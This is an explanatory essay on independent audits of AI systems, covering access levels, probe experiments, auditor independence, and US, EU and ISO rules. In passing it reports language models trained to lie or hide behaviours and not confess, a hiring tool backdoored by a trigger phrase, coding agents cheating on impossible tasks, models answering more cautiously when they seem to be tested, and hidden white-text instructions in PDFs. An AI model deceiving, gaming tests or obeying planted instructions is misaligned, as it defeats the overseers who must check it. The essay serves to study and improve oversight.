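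Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that "these auditors need access to people, primarily", and that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. That is an exaggeration, since an auditor can count the women in a file without talking to anyone. But an engineer can quickly tell the auditor which of forty spreadsheets the company trained on.

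### The least access for each claim

| Claim | Least access that could support it | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The training data are free of systematic bias | A sample of records that the auditor draws, the applicants' group membership, an account of how the company compiled the data, and an independent measure to check the ratings against | Any access to the model, even its weights |
| The adversarial testing was comprehensive | The test plan, full logs of the attacks and a chance to question the testers | The tool's outputs |
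| Privacy protections held in simulations | Logs of the simulated attacks and proof of which version the testers attacked | The vendor's summary of the results |

Neither a model's outputs nor its weights can support a claim about its training data. If managers rated women lower than men, a model trained on those ratings could have the same weights whether the ratings were unfair or accurate.

To check the claim about adversarial testing, an auditor with access to the system's outputs can try new attacks. A plausible attack that works may expose a gap in the original tests. If all the new attacks fail, the auditor still does not know what the original testers tried. Repeating some of the original tests may also require more than access to outputs. For example, if the threat model includes a dishonest employee who can read the weights, the auditor needs access to the weights too.

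The logs are enough to check a past privacy test. To run a new membership test, an outsider needs the model's outputs and two sets of records, one known to be in the training data and one known not to be. Cebere and colleagues note that the two sets need no correction if the company randomly set aside some of its data before training, as developers often do for their own tests. Giving the auditor a sample of both the training data and the data set aside would take the company little effort and make the test much more reliable. A canary test requires more access, because someone has to add records to the data before training.

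Disproving a claim can take much less access than supporting it. For example, a member of the public who gets the hiring tool to print a real applicant's letter has shown that it leaks applicants' data.

### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. One is that an AI system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. If someone had trained the hiring tool to give a score of 100 to any application containing a certain odd phrase, an auditor would be very unlikely to think of that phrase.

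Black-box access also prevents an auditor from distinguishing between the parts of a system. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

An auditor with the weights can use the gradient to find which small change to an input would do the most damage, instead of searching by trial and error. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working on open models, where they had full access, and then trying the attacks on the closed ones. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can also check whether a few new examples bring back abilities that the developer tried to remove. Access to data has also let researchers search widely used training sets and find hateful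 and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

In 2024, Cen and Alur argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least black-box access. Unlike a model's documentation alone, this access provides concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, works regardless of the system's internal design, and produces results that reflect how the system behaves in practice.

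The two positions are compatible, since the minimum access for an audit may not be enough for a rigorous one. The practical disagreement is over when an auditor should get more than the minimum, because stronger access also brings more risk. Neither paper measured how much each increase in access improves an audit.

### Varying access, queries and computing

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published such measurements in November. Their automated auditor is a probe, a small neural network that learns to answer one question about another model. The experiments followed these steps:

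1. The researchers chose a question to which they already knew the answers.
2. They trained the probe on examples with the right answers, starting with only the target model's outputs.
3. They gave the probe more access one level at a time, first to scores or probabilities and then to hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. Each time, they kept what the probe had already learned and added a new part to read the new information.
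4. They tested the probe on examples it had not seen.
5. They repeated this for many combinations of access, number of queries and probe size, with 64 runs of each combination.

If a probe with less access can do as well as one with more access by making more queries, extra queries can replace the missing access for that task.

The first task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding or penalising the gap during training so that its size varied widely. The probe used 4 to 100 queries at a time and had 500 to 200,000 parameters.

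Access to the hidden layers made little difference, reducing the average error by 1 to 3 percentage points. Making more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points when the probe was at least moderate in size, and using a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. With 100 queries and a large probe, estimates from the outputs alone were quite accurate.

The gap between two groups' selection rates is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor could measure it without a probe, by counting how often each group is selected. If both rates are near 50%, the measured gap has a standard error of about 10 percentage points with 100 queries and 1 point with 10,000. For a question like this, an auditor should probably ask for more queries before asking for the weights.

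In the second task, the probe had to detect a developer that cheated by altering the tool's responses. For example, the developer might receive a test application that the tool would reject, and return the tool's result for a similar application that it accepts. The researchers simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they looked for a similar input that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

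With only predictions, the probe's AUC was about 0.50, no better than guessing, and neither more queries nor a larger probe helped. On average, access to the score raised the AUC by 0.08, and access to the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it preserved details of the input that later layers had lost. When the probe could see more than predictions, additional queries helped only up to about 100 per classifier.

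These figures depend on how well the developer hides the swap. When the researchers did not match the confidence, the swap could be detected almost perfectly from the score alone. The task also assumes that the auditor has no second way to query the model. A real auditor might submit the same application through an ordinary customer's account and compare the two decisions. That could expose the swap using outputs alone, unless the vendor recognised the account.

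The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive, then asked whether simple statements were true, such as whether Bishkek is a city. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives the average AUC for the largest probe.

| Model | Text and probabilities, 3,000 replies | One hidden layer added, 100 replies | One hidden layer added, 3,000 replies |
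|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemma | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

For Mistral, 3,000 replies without a hidden layer were better than 100 with one. For Gemma the two were about equal, and for Qwen the hidden layer helped far more than the extra replies. An access rule based on tests of Mistral would therefore be a poor guide to Qwen. Across the four models, the first hidden layer given to the probe added 0.13 to the AUC on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Changing the probe's size moved the AUC by less than 0.05 at any level of access with 3,000 replies, but by 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the model, with 100 replies and one hidden layer.

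The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, a model lied by choosing a different answer to a hazardous question from the one it gave under neutral conditions. The AUC there was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance. Adding more training replies often made the results on new lies slightly worse, and more access also made them worse for some kinds of lies, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the original lies. An auditor who reports that a lie detector found nothing should therefore say which kinds of lies it was trained on.

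### How far the experiments settle the debate

The results support Casper and colleagues on altered responses, where predictions alone were useless, and to a lesser extent on lies. They are evidence against a rule that an auditor always needs full access. But the experiments used no access beyond activations, which Casper and colleagues class as grey-box. They did not use gradients to attack a model, fine-tune a model or examine its training data. The comparison therefore did not test most of the methods in the 2024 argument, and it did not cover resistance to attack or the privacy of training data.

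The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny. Each had five numerical inputs and 865 parameters, and the researchers drew its training data from simple bell curves. A hundred queries cover five numbers far better than they cover the text of a CV, so an auditor could probably make many more queries to the real hiring tool before further ones stopped helping.

The researchers could also train their probe for fairness gaps on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps they had measured, while the auditor of the hiring tool has one tool and does not know its gap. The paper's main charts show the best of the 64 runs, which a real auditor could not identify without the correct answers. However, a better-designed probe might achieve more with the same access. Goyal and colleagues accept that the three tasks do not represent all audits. They suggest that rules should specify access, data and computing together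 for each purpose, which seems right even if their particular numbers do not apply to other audits.

Access also helps only if the auditor can use it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, used a second model to write many varied prompts and raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's activations did worse, although they helped with models that were easier to audit. One lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The agent sometimes neglected its tools or could not distinguish useful evidence from noise.

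*AuditBench* is weaker evidence for ordinary black-box audits than it looks. Its best tool sends the model raw text without the usual chat formatting, which a public chatbot may not allow. A more capable investigator might also have made better use of the model's activations. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with the weights and training data discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not.

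Giving an auditor extra documents can also have unpredictable effects. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used AI auditors to test whether coding agents would cheat on impossible tasks, and scored the cheating from 1 to 10. In one pairing of auditor and agent, giving the auditor a real codebase to draw on lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. In another, giving it records of the agent's past behaviour raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase also appeared when the auditor was given only a short description of the test that had produced the records. Anyone relying on such an auditor should try several set-ups before trusting the score from one.

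### Companies' objections and safer ways to give access

AI companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that a model's probabilities can reveal details of its architecture, and that information about how a company selects its training data could help competitors. An evaluator might leak a list of weaknesses in the safeguards, or misuse a version of the model without safeguards. The hiring tool's training data contain personal information about 100,000 people. Supervising the auditors also takes staff time.

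Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks through confidentiality agreements, training and legal duties. They add that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to carry its secrets to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. Technical and physical methods can also let an auditor examine something without taking it away.

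In **on-site work**, the auditor uses a computer on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site, with over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes US government data centres where approved researchers analyse sensitive records. The researchers bring no electronics, and staff release their results only after a review. On-site work makes it easier to question staff, and Anthropic's chief executive has proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. But being on site does not guarantee that auditors can access what they need. In an August 2026 investigation of a hacking incident, researchers working at OpenAI's offices could not query the main model involved.

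An auditor can test a model through secure remote queries, sending instructions to the company's servers, which run the test and return the result. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the auditor can run any white-box test without being able to copy the weights. Such a system is hard to build because someone could reconstruct the model from the answers to certain combinations of queries. The company therefore needs a right to object to a request, and someone else should decide whether the objection is fair.

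**Running the auditor's code on unseen data.** OpenMined proposes a system for this. For the hiring tool, it would work as follows:

1. The vendor gives the auditor fake applications in the same format as the real ones.
2. The auditor writes a program to compare the ratings of men and women, and tests it on the fake applications.
3. The vendor reads the program and, if it approves, runs it on the real applications.
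4. The auditor receives only the approved result, such as a table of averages.

This might ease the conflict with the EU's rule against passing ethnicity records to another party, provided the totals do not identify anyone. It works well for counting, but to search for label bias, experts also need to read some applications and rate them again, which they could do on-site.

The vendor could also run the program on a cleaned copy of the data. For audits that combine data from several organisations, OpenMined recommends secure enclaves, the kind of trusted hardware that WhatsApp's Private Processing uses. In this audit, an enclave's attestation would show that the vendor had not altered the auditor's program, but not that the vendor had loaded the right applications.

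Cryptography has a similar limit. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. According to *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), such a proof can certify a claim about a model relative to a dataset that the company has committed to, but proving that the dataset is authentic requires something else, such as a trusted source. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) applies trusted hardware to training that adds noise to protect privacy. A company has a motive to skip the noise because it makes the model less accurate. The hardware either protects the steps that matter for privacy or allows them to be audited later.

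### Who draws the sample

Genuine evidence can still mislead an auditor if the vendor selects it. Suppose managers rated 100,000 applications and 10% of the ratings are unfair. If the auditor draws 400 applications at random and experts recognise the unfair ratings, the estimated share of unfair ratings will be within about 3 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. If the vendor chooses the 400, it can take them all from the 90,000 with fair ratings. Letting the vendor choose a larger sample would not help, because the margin of error is valid only for random samples.

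The vendor should publish a hash of the complete file before the auditor chooses which record numbers to check. A vendor that knows the choice in advance can correct those records and leave the rest. The auditor also needs to check that the file is complete, perhaps by comparing the number of applications with the employers' own figures. It makes sense to sample small groups separately, since 400 random applications would include only about four people from a group that makes up 1% of the data.

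*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same order to language models. The company commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the company returns a score with a zero-knowledge proof that those weights produced it. The auditor sees neither the weights nor the training data. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for the operations the researchers measured, and checking it took under half a second. The proof does not show how the company trained the model, and a buyer would still have to confirm that the product uses the same weights.

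Samples of a model's behaviour may also be unrepresentative, because a model may respond differently when its input shows signs of an audit. Krywko reports that the research organisation Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Chiodo therefore wants auditors to sample behaviour where nothing signals a test, for example from logs of ordinary use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of past use do not help to anticipate new problems. An auditor needs the logs to estimate how often known failures occur, and must also attack the model deliberately to look for failures that have not happened yet.

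## What makes an auditor independent

An auditor with every record and a copy of the weights can still produce a misleading report if the vendor can influence the auditor. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and model access. They also require that evaluators can run the tests, repeat them and keep doing so over time. An academic with a month's access might write an honest report on the hiring tool but be unable to check next year's version.

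### Conditions a reader can check

Nobody can observe undue influence directly, but a reader can check for the arrangements that create it. Most of them are in the contract.

| Condition | What to ask for | How an audit of the hiring tool could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the vendor selects the auditor | The appointment letter and a list of other firms approached | The vendor talks to four firms and hires the one with the easiest criteria |
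| The auditor's income does not depend on the vendor | Fees, gifts and credits, as a share of the auditor's budget | The vendor provides 40% of the firm's revenue |
| The auditor did not help build the tool or its controls | Earlier consulting contracts | The firm designed the bias test that it now reviews |
| The vendor cannot edit, delay or bury the report | The publication clause | The vendor must approve the text |
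| A bad finding does not cost the auditor future work | Length of the contract and terms for ending it | The vendor can cancel next year's audit without giving a reason |

An auditor that reviews its own work is not independent of it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. If the firm overlooked a kind of attack when designing the controls, it will probably overlook it again when testing them, even if everyone involved is honest.

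A vendor that can withhold reports can also mislead readers even when each audit is done honestly. Suppose the hiring tool's true impact ratio is 0.78 and an audit measures it with a standard error of 0.05. One audit then has about a 34% chance of reporting 0.80 or more. If the vendor commissions three such audits on separate samples and publishes only the best, the chance that the published figure is 0.80 or more rises to 72%. Registering each audit publicly before it starts would at least let readers notice when a report is missing. The vendor should still see a draft so that it can correct factual errors and point out trade secrets. A fixed two-week review, with a public record of any changes, would allow this without giving the vendor a veto.

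The prospect of losing future work may be the hardest problem to remove. If a firm makes $20,000 from each yearly audit and expects to keep the client for six more years, a harsh report that ends the relationship costs it $120,000. Missing a fault costs it nothing unless somebody finds the fault later. A firm that misses faults also risks its reputation, but that risk doesn't always prevent bad audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books despite this risk and later collapsed. Reputation is probably a weaker restraint on AI auditors, because applicants rejected over a biased score rarely learn the reason. A five-year contract that the vendor cannot cancel would help more, although the auditor may become more cautious about criticizing the vendor in the fifth year.

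### Firms, nonprofits and government institutes

The table below compares five kinds of auditor against the same conditions. It describes typical arrangements, which a good contract or law can improve.

| Auditor | Who selects it | Who pays | Part in building the system | Company's control over the report | Cost of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid firm | The company | The company | Possible, if it also sells advice | Depends on the contract | May lose the client |
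| Nonprofit using the company's computing credits | The nonprofit itself | Donors, with credits from the company | Usually none | None, unless it agreed to terms for access | May lose the credits |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Possible, if it advises on safeguards | Depends on the law or the access agreement | May lose voluntary access |
| Embedded evaluator | Depends on the scheme | Ideally an outside body | Tends to grow with time | The company may insist on clearance | May lose the post, or a later job at the company |
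| AI model from the same family | Whoever runs the audit | Whoever runs the audit | Shares parts with the audited system | Depends on who runs it | Falls on whoever runs it |

A paid firm usually isn't independent in how it is selected and paid, but its findings can still be useful. For example, Trail of Bits' public report on WhatsApp's Private Processing included faults that Meta, its client, had left unfixed. A published record of such reports is better evidence about a firm's independence than the fact that it was paid, though the record is less reassuring if clients can decide after an audit whether to publish the report.

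An unpaid nonprofit auditor can still depend on the developer for resources. If it needs $30,000 worth of queries to test a model and the developer provides them as credits, the developer can stop the research without criticising it, by declining to renew the credits. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control if nobody can withdraw it during the funded period, but a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. They also cite the researcher Meredith Whittaker, who argues that people who depend on industry resources feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise their access, even if nobody censors them. Buying queries at the public price with grant money would solve much of this problem, but not for unreleased models.

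Adan and colleagues found this dependence in 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing, funding and model access never achieved more than partial independence. The researchers assessed documents and did not measure whether anyone had softened a finding, so the study shows who could interfere but not how often they did.

Government institutes don't depend on the companies they audit for income, but they may need a company's consent to test a model before release. If no law gives the institute a right of access, a developer that dislikes one report can refuse to cooperate with the next audit. An institute can also depend on other institutes. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led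 the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran the models itself.

Public funding creates a conflict of interest when the government uses the system being audited. Britain's Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's test of police facial recognition and published the results more than a year after police chiefs learned that the system was biased. No private vendor was paying the laboratory, but the government controlled when the results were released.

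### Evaluators embedded in the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists this among current approaches to outside assessment, alongside independent audits, certification and government approval before release.

The main argument for embedding evaluators is that it gives them more access. An evaluator who comes in every day can ask the engineers which data they used, examine a model months before release and notice when the company quietly drops a planned test. A visitor with one week can do little of this, and the company can prepare for the visit. Like other on-site work, embedding also keeps the weights and the training data in the building.

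The objection to having evaluators work closely with a company's staff is cultural capture, in which evaluators gradually adopt the outlook of the people they are supposed to check. Even without a bribe, an evaluator who has lunch with the safety team for a year and comes to respect them may start to accept "they are working on it" as an adequate answer to a serious fault. Some evaluators may also hope to work at the company later.

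Banking provides a precedent, because American regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision after the financial crisis. Beim's report described examiners as too deferential to the banks, and one person he interviewed said that capture had set in within three weeks. Evaluators invited by an AI company could face the same risk, though the comparison is imperfect because bank examiners had legal powers that these evaluators would lack.

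In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. Any voluntary scheme depends on the company's permission, which is a weakness whatever the evaluator's character, because a company that lets evaluators in can also ask them to leave. Evaluators working on site may still lack useful access, as the outside researchers at OpenAI's offices found.

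Embedding evaluators in a company is probably worthwhile if someone else judges the evidence they collect. The embedded evaluators could collect logs and interview staff, and a second team that has never worked at the company could decide how serious each problem is. Comparing the two teams' ratings would also be a rough test for capture. If the embedded team calls 20 of 50 problems serious and the outside team calls 35 serious, the embedded team may have become too lenient. It may also know something the outsiders missed, so the teams would have to discuss the 15 or more cases where they disagree. Rotating evaluators every year would further reduce the risk of capture, but each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

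### A proposal for grading independence

Auditors usually declare themselves independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, proposed three grades instead, each from 0 to 3, for audits of AI agents and audits that AI agents carry out. The grades cover who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and how hard it would be to falsify the evidence.

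| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared AI components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records that an outside party has witnessed |
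| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared trained component, and fixed checks that anyone can repeat without the auditee | Records produced in secure hardware that proves which software made them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets 3 for control, but gets 0 overall if the audit uses the same model as the audited system and relies on that system's self-reports. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum of 2 on every scale for high-risk systems. If either side refuses to say which model it uses, the second grade cannot exceed 1. A named person, never an AI system, must sign the conclusion.

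The second scale matters only when the auditor uses AI. Experts who rate a sample of old applications by hand share no software with the hiring tool, though they may share the managers' prejudices. But if the tool uses a language model to read applications, and the auditor uses a model from the same family to look for hidden instructions that the tool missed, the auditor's model is likely to miss them too.

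Let *p* be the probability that the tool misses a hidden instruction, and suppose that the auditor's model misses the same proportion. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, the probability that both miss is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If the tool and the auditor each miss 10% of the instructions (*p* = 10%), the tool would miss 100 in a test with 1,000. When their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the auditor would catch 90 of those 100, leaving 10, or 1% of all the instructions, that both miss. The auditor would miss all 100 if the misses were perfectly correlated (ρ = 1).

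Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the misses have a common cause when the auditor is from the same family. This makes ρ about 0.89, so the auditor catches only about 10 of the 100. More copies of the same model barely help, because every copy misses the 90 instructions with the common cause.

Models from different vendors make fewer of the same mistakes, but they are far from independent. If each pair among *n* auditors has correlation ρ, together they are worth

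*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring text rather than auditing systems, so the figure for audits may differ. It is still a reason for an auditor to use some checks that involve no trained model, such as a short program that searches each PDF for white text.

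Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often an audit would find and report a fault that the system had missed. A company's own team using the same model family would do so 5.9% of the time for two of the four kinds of fault they consider, and never for the others. An outside firm with the same model family and better evidence would succeed 8.9% of the time for three kinds of fault. An internal team with different technology and the best evidence would succeed at least 51.6% of the time for all four. On these figures, hiring an outside auditor achieves little if it uses the same model family.

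However, the ranking depends heavily on numbers that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose. They assume, without measuring either figure, that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds and an outside firm 90%. If a frightened internal team reported only 5% of its findings, the outside firm would rank higher in the same model.

Using the lowest grade is sensible because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. Strong evidence can't make up for an auditor who will sign anything. But Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence aren't necessarily equally strong. Splitting one level of a scale in two could also change an audit's grade without any change to the audit.

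The scale for control is also too coarse to replace the conditions in the contract. A firm the vendor hires gets a 2 even if it designed the vendor's controls or the vendor can rewrite its report. The nonprofit with free credits fits none of the levels well, because the company neither hires it nor owes it access. Publishing all three grades with the contract terms would be more useful than publishing only the lowest grade.

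### The White House accord

The most prominent American commitment to outside auditing says little about independence. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

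1. Internal controls monitor the models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

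The fourth layer offers some protection because the auditor can report to directors who don't manage the people under review, but those directors still owe their duties to the company. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation, with a vague reference to future laws. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

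Desai points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore keep its promise by hiring the firm that designed its controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers from stricter rules. Her objection is still sound, because two developers could each claim to have met the third commitment after audits of very different quality.

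The accord does not list bias or privacy among its risks. It is relevant to adversarial resilience where the controls are meant to stop people from misusing a model for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, but it does not specify a threat model or how much testing to do.

### State laws

Three American states passed measures on AI auditing in 2026. According to the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of these measures, Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to commission independent third-party audits every year. It also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. Developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks that covers mitigations, cybersecurity and internal governance, and the audits check whether they comply with the law's safety requirements.

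A developer with an annual duty to be audited can't stop having audits after a bad report, although it may still prefer a different auditor next time. A duty to publish also makes it harder to hide the result. The Illinois framework is about catastrophes, so an audit of it would not normally test a system for bias or check for leaks of personal data. The audit may cover resistance to attackers where an attack could contribute to a catastrophe.

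California passed two measures meant to work together. SB 813 calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", the state's term for outside bodies that check AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Neither measure is itself a test for bias, resilience or privacy, though the standards could eventually cover some or all of them.

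Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how the state might license such organisations and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027. Until then, the state has no licence to award and no required tests.

### EU conformity assessment

A conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows that a high-risk AI system meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act before putting it on the market. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its own quality management system and technical documents and declares that the AI system complies. Under the proposal above, such a self-assessment would usually get a 0 or a 1 for control.

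Some systems must be assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national government has designated for this work. Providers of biometric systems such as facial recognition can avoid this step if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. AI in products such as medical devices follows those products' existing assessment procedures, which often involve an outside body.

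The Act sets out the independence of notified bodies in more detail than the White House accord does for auditors. A notified body must be independent of the provider and its competitors, must not help design or sell the systems it assesses, and must not offer consultancy that would conflict with its judgement. But the provider can generally choose its notified body, and pays for the work. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority assesses it instead, so the provider cannot choose its assessor.

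The Act covers more of the three claims than the American measures do. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions manipulated training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality, which plausibly include extracting somebody's application from the hiring tool. The rest of privacy falls mainly under data protection law. A vendor could therefore examine all three subjects without anyone outside the company checking its work.

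### Certificates for management systems

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, covering its policies, responsibilities, and how it assesses and reduces risks. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body to audit it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies, such as how competent their auditors must be and how they plan audits. An accreditation body may check that the certification body meets those requirements.

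The general rules for certification bodies, on which ISO/IEC 42006 builds, forbid them to sell management-system consultancy, which deals with the most obvious form of self-review. The rules allow clients to pay the certification body, but treat the payment as a potential threat to impartiality that the body must manage. Accreditors can catch a certification body that has untrained staff or a side consulting business, but they do not repeat every audit.

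A certificate also covers the management system rather than any particular AI model. ISO/IEC 42001 lists fairness, security, robustness and privacy among the objectives an organisation may consider, but it sets no maximum gap in error rates between groups, doesn't require testing against any particular attack and sets no limit on ε. The hiring tool's vendor could earn the certificate with a documented process for dealing with bias, and a separate audit could still find that the tool selects women at 70% of the rate for men.

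The table summarises how far each instrument deals with the three claims.

| Instrument | Bias | Adversarial resilience | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Not among its stated risks | Only through controls on misuse and hacking | Not among its stated risks |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not its subject | Where it bears on catastrophic risk | Not its subject |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Depends on standards still to come | Depends on standards still to come | Depends on standards still to come |
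| Virginia HB 797 | No test yet | No test yet | No test yet |
| EU conformity assessment | Yes, under Article 10 | Yes, under Article 15 | Partly, through attacks on confidentiality |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | No test; certifiers review how the company manages the risk | Same | Same |

### Licensing and the people it could exclude

The case for licensing is that buyers can't easily tell a good audit from a bad one. Suppose one firm offers to audit the hiring tool for $60,000, with 200 hours of tests, and another offers a favourable report for $8,000 after two days' work. If employers accept either report, the vendor has little reason to pay for the first. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a commercial auditor, makes this point in asking for rules to accompany the White House accord. It argues that a credible market protects both the public and careful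 auditors, who would otherwise be undercut. New York's experience supports this, since some auditors under Local Law 144 used randomly generated scores in a tool's audit.

Licensing could exclude the worst firms by requiring minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a review of past work. It would also let a regulator revoke an auditor's licence. An auditor who risks losing a licence has a stronger reason to report a fault than one who risks only minor embarrassment.

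Licensing could exclude people who never wanted to sell audits. ProPublica's journalists tested COMPAS, Lighthouse Reports analysed Amsterdam's welfare model, and academics have sent fictitious job applications to employers for decades. None of them needed permission from the organisations they examined, and those organisations could not fire them. By the conditions above, they are often more independent than a licensed firm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists greater diversity of perspectives and expertise as one advantage of outside assessment, and restricting audits to a few accredited firms would lose much of that diversity.

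Because California bans unregistered audits, the definition of an audit matters. If it covered every independent assessment of an AI system, a professor who wanted to test a system with 5,000 invented applications would have to register first. A company that disliked the results could then complain about the professor's registration instead of answering the findings. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models already risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has prompted calls for a legal safe harbour.

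A state could require a licence only for audits required by law, or for reports that a company uses to show compliance, and leave everyone free to test a system and publish the results. Accounting works similarly, in that a company's statutory accounts need a qualified auditor but any journalist can read and criticise them. The registration fee and paperwork would still burden a university group or small nonprofit that wanted to do official audits, so a cheaper route would be sensible.

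Unlicensed outsiders can't replace licensed auditors, because they rarely get the training data or the logs. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. A licensing scheme that gave selected firms privileged access and exposed everyone else to penalties would be a good example.

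## What the scope of an audit leaves out

Even an independent auditor with full access examines only part of what a buyer cares about, and that part is the scope of the audit. The scope has six dimensions, and a finding that is true within it can be false just outside it on any of them, as in these invented findings about the hiring tool.

| Dimension | True within the scope | False outside it |
|---|---|---|
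| System boundary | The model ignored every hidden instruction that testers gave it as plain text | The PDF software turns white text into a heading, and the model obeys it |
| Version | Version 2.0 selects women at 90% of men's rate | Version 2.1, released a month later, selects them at 74% |
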